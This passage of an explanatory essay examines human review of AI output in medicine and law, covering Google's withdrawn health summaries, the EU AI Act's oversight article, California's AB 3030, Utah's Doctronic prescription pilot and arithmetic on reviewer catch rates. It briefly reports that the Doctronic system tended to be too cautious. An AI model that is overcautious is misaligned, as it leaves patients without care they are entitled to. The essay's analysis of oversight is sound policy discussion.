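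In January 2026, Google removed its AI summaries for some health searches after an investigation by *The Guardian*. The summaries gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for differences such as age and sex, so a person with serious liver disease could have wrongly concluded that their results were fine. The newspaper found that slightly different wording could still produce a summary. The removal protected people who later ran the original searches, but anyone who had already cancelled an appointment after reading a summary would not have heard about the correction.

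A physician could not read every search summary, but a company can still restrict what the model answers. For questions about test results, it could show a hospital's own page instead of a summary. This would hurt people who would have understood the summary and have no doctor to ask, but it would prevent errors that later review would find too late.

### What the law asks of reviewers

The law can require human review without requiring that the review catch errors. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or in sorting emergency patients, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias.

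Article 14 was due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Awareness of automation bias is unlikely to be enough. In Qazi's first trial, wrong advice lowered doctors' scores even though they had been trained to question a model's output. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, but a deployer could measure a reviewer's catch rate by planting errors. A nurse who catches all 11 planted errors probably has a catch rate above 75%, since a nurse with a 75% rate would catch all 11 only about 4% of the time. The planted errors would need to resemble real ones and include omissions.

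Under California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to a patient about her health must tell her so and explain how to reach a human. The clinic can leave out this notice if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message.

This gives clinics a reason to have someone read each draft, and it spares patients a warning on messages that a professional has approved. But the exemption applies whether or not the review catches any errors. In Biro's experiment, most of the doctors missed each error. If they had been writing to real patients in California, their review would have allowed the clinic to send those replies without the notice. The patient with signs of a blood clot would then have had less reason to question a reply that did not treat her symptoms as urgent. A notice alone might not have changed her mind, but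 a telephone number beside it could have helped.

Utah's agreements keep a licensed physician's name on every prescription, even when no physician has seen it. That makes someone answerable for the result but doesn't add a check. Utah can waive only its own rules, and Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises questions under federal law, such as whether the AI is a medical device that needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration.

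### Should a person approve every decision?

Many physicians think clinical decisions still need a physician's oversight. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk whenever that oversight is inadequate, because medicine also involves "judgment, context, and accountability". In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for an end to the Doctronic pilot (Fierce Healthcare, *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*). The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board in a June letter to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

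A reviewer can be worth keeping even if she is no more accurate than the model. She may know something that is missing from the record, such as that the patient tends to play down symptoms. She can also stop a strange answer of a kind that never came up in testing, which matters because a pilot with a few hundred patients can't rule out a rare disaster. Where one error can kill, catching even a third of errors is worth several minutes of her time.

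Early results from Doctronic's pilot are more favourable to the AI. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, the disagreements mostly involved mild risks, and the system tended to be too cautious. Comparing the AI's agreement rate with the rate among clinicians is better than using a fixed target of 95%, because it allows for how much clinicians differ. But the State describes the data as early, and the independent evaluation had only just begun.

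Marks & Clerk argues that relying on a human reviewer often gives false reassurance. A model may process thousands of pages in the time a lawyer takes to read one, so an organisation that adopted it for speed has a reason to let review become a formality. Reviewers also tend to accept what they expected to find. A lawyer who asks for cases that support her argument is less likely to check them than cases that go against it.

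The reassurance of human review can itself do harm if it leads an organisation to neglect other precautions. Suppose 20 in 1,000 drafts are wrong and a clinic assumes that its nurses catch 90% of them. It expects two wrong replies to reach patients, so it may see no need to copy doses from the prescription record. If the nurses actually catch a third, about 13 get through. This is a strong argument against relying on untested review, but a weaker one for abolishing review. Marks & Clerk itself recommends concentrating reviewers on the riskiest output and giving them enough time to check it.

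Some evidence also supports letting a model act alone when it is more accurate than a person working with it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. In NOHARM, too, doctors who could consult a model scored below many of the AI systems working alone.

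A simple calculation shows how a reviewer can make a good model worse. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of those that she corrects, and f the share of right outputs that she replaces with something wrong. She improves accuracy only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

If a reviewer corrects a third of a model's wrong outputs, and 20% of outputs are wrong, she can spoil up to about 8% of the right ones before she does more harm than good. If only 2% are wrong, she can spoil no more than 0.7%, or about one in 147. A reviewer who keeps correcting and spoiling outputs at the same rates can therefore go from useful to harmful as the model improves. This comparison treats all errors as equal, though. If she corrects fatal doses and introduces clumsy sentences, she is worth keeping even when she lowers overall accuracy.

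Waiting for a reviewer can also hurt patients. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that patients' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US. He has an interest in the argument, and slow renewals cause only some of those deaths. But a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for approval is worse off than one who waits a few days for an acne cream. The case for automatic approval is therefore stronger for the blood pressure tablets, although an error could also do more harm.

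Most experiments that favour the model alone measure its average performance on prepared cases, where it has all the information it will get. A clinic would need to compare its own nurses, the model, and the two together on its own messages. Even if the model alone did best, the clinic would still need to review some of its replies to detect a later rise in the error rate, for example from 1% to 5%. If nurses reviewed 100 randomly chosen replies a month and caught half the errors they read, then at a 5% error rate they would find two or three errors in a typical month and have about an 8% chance of finding none.
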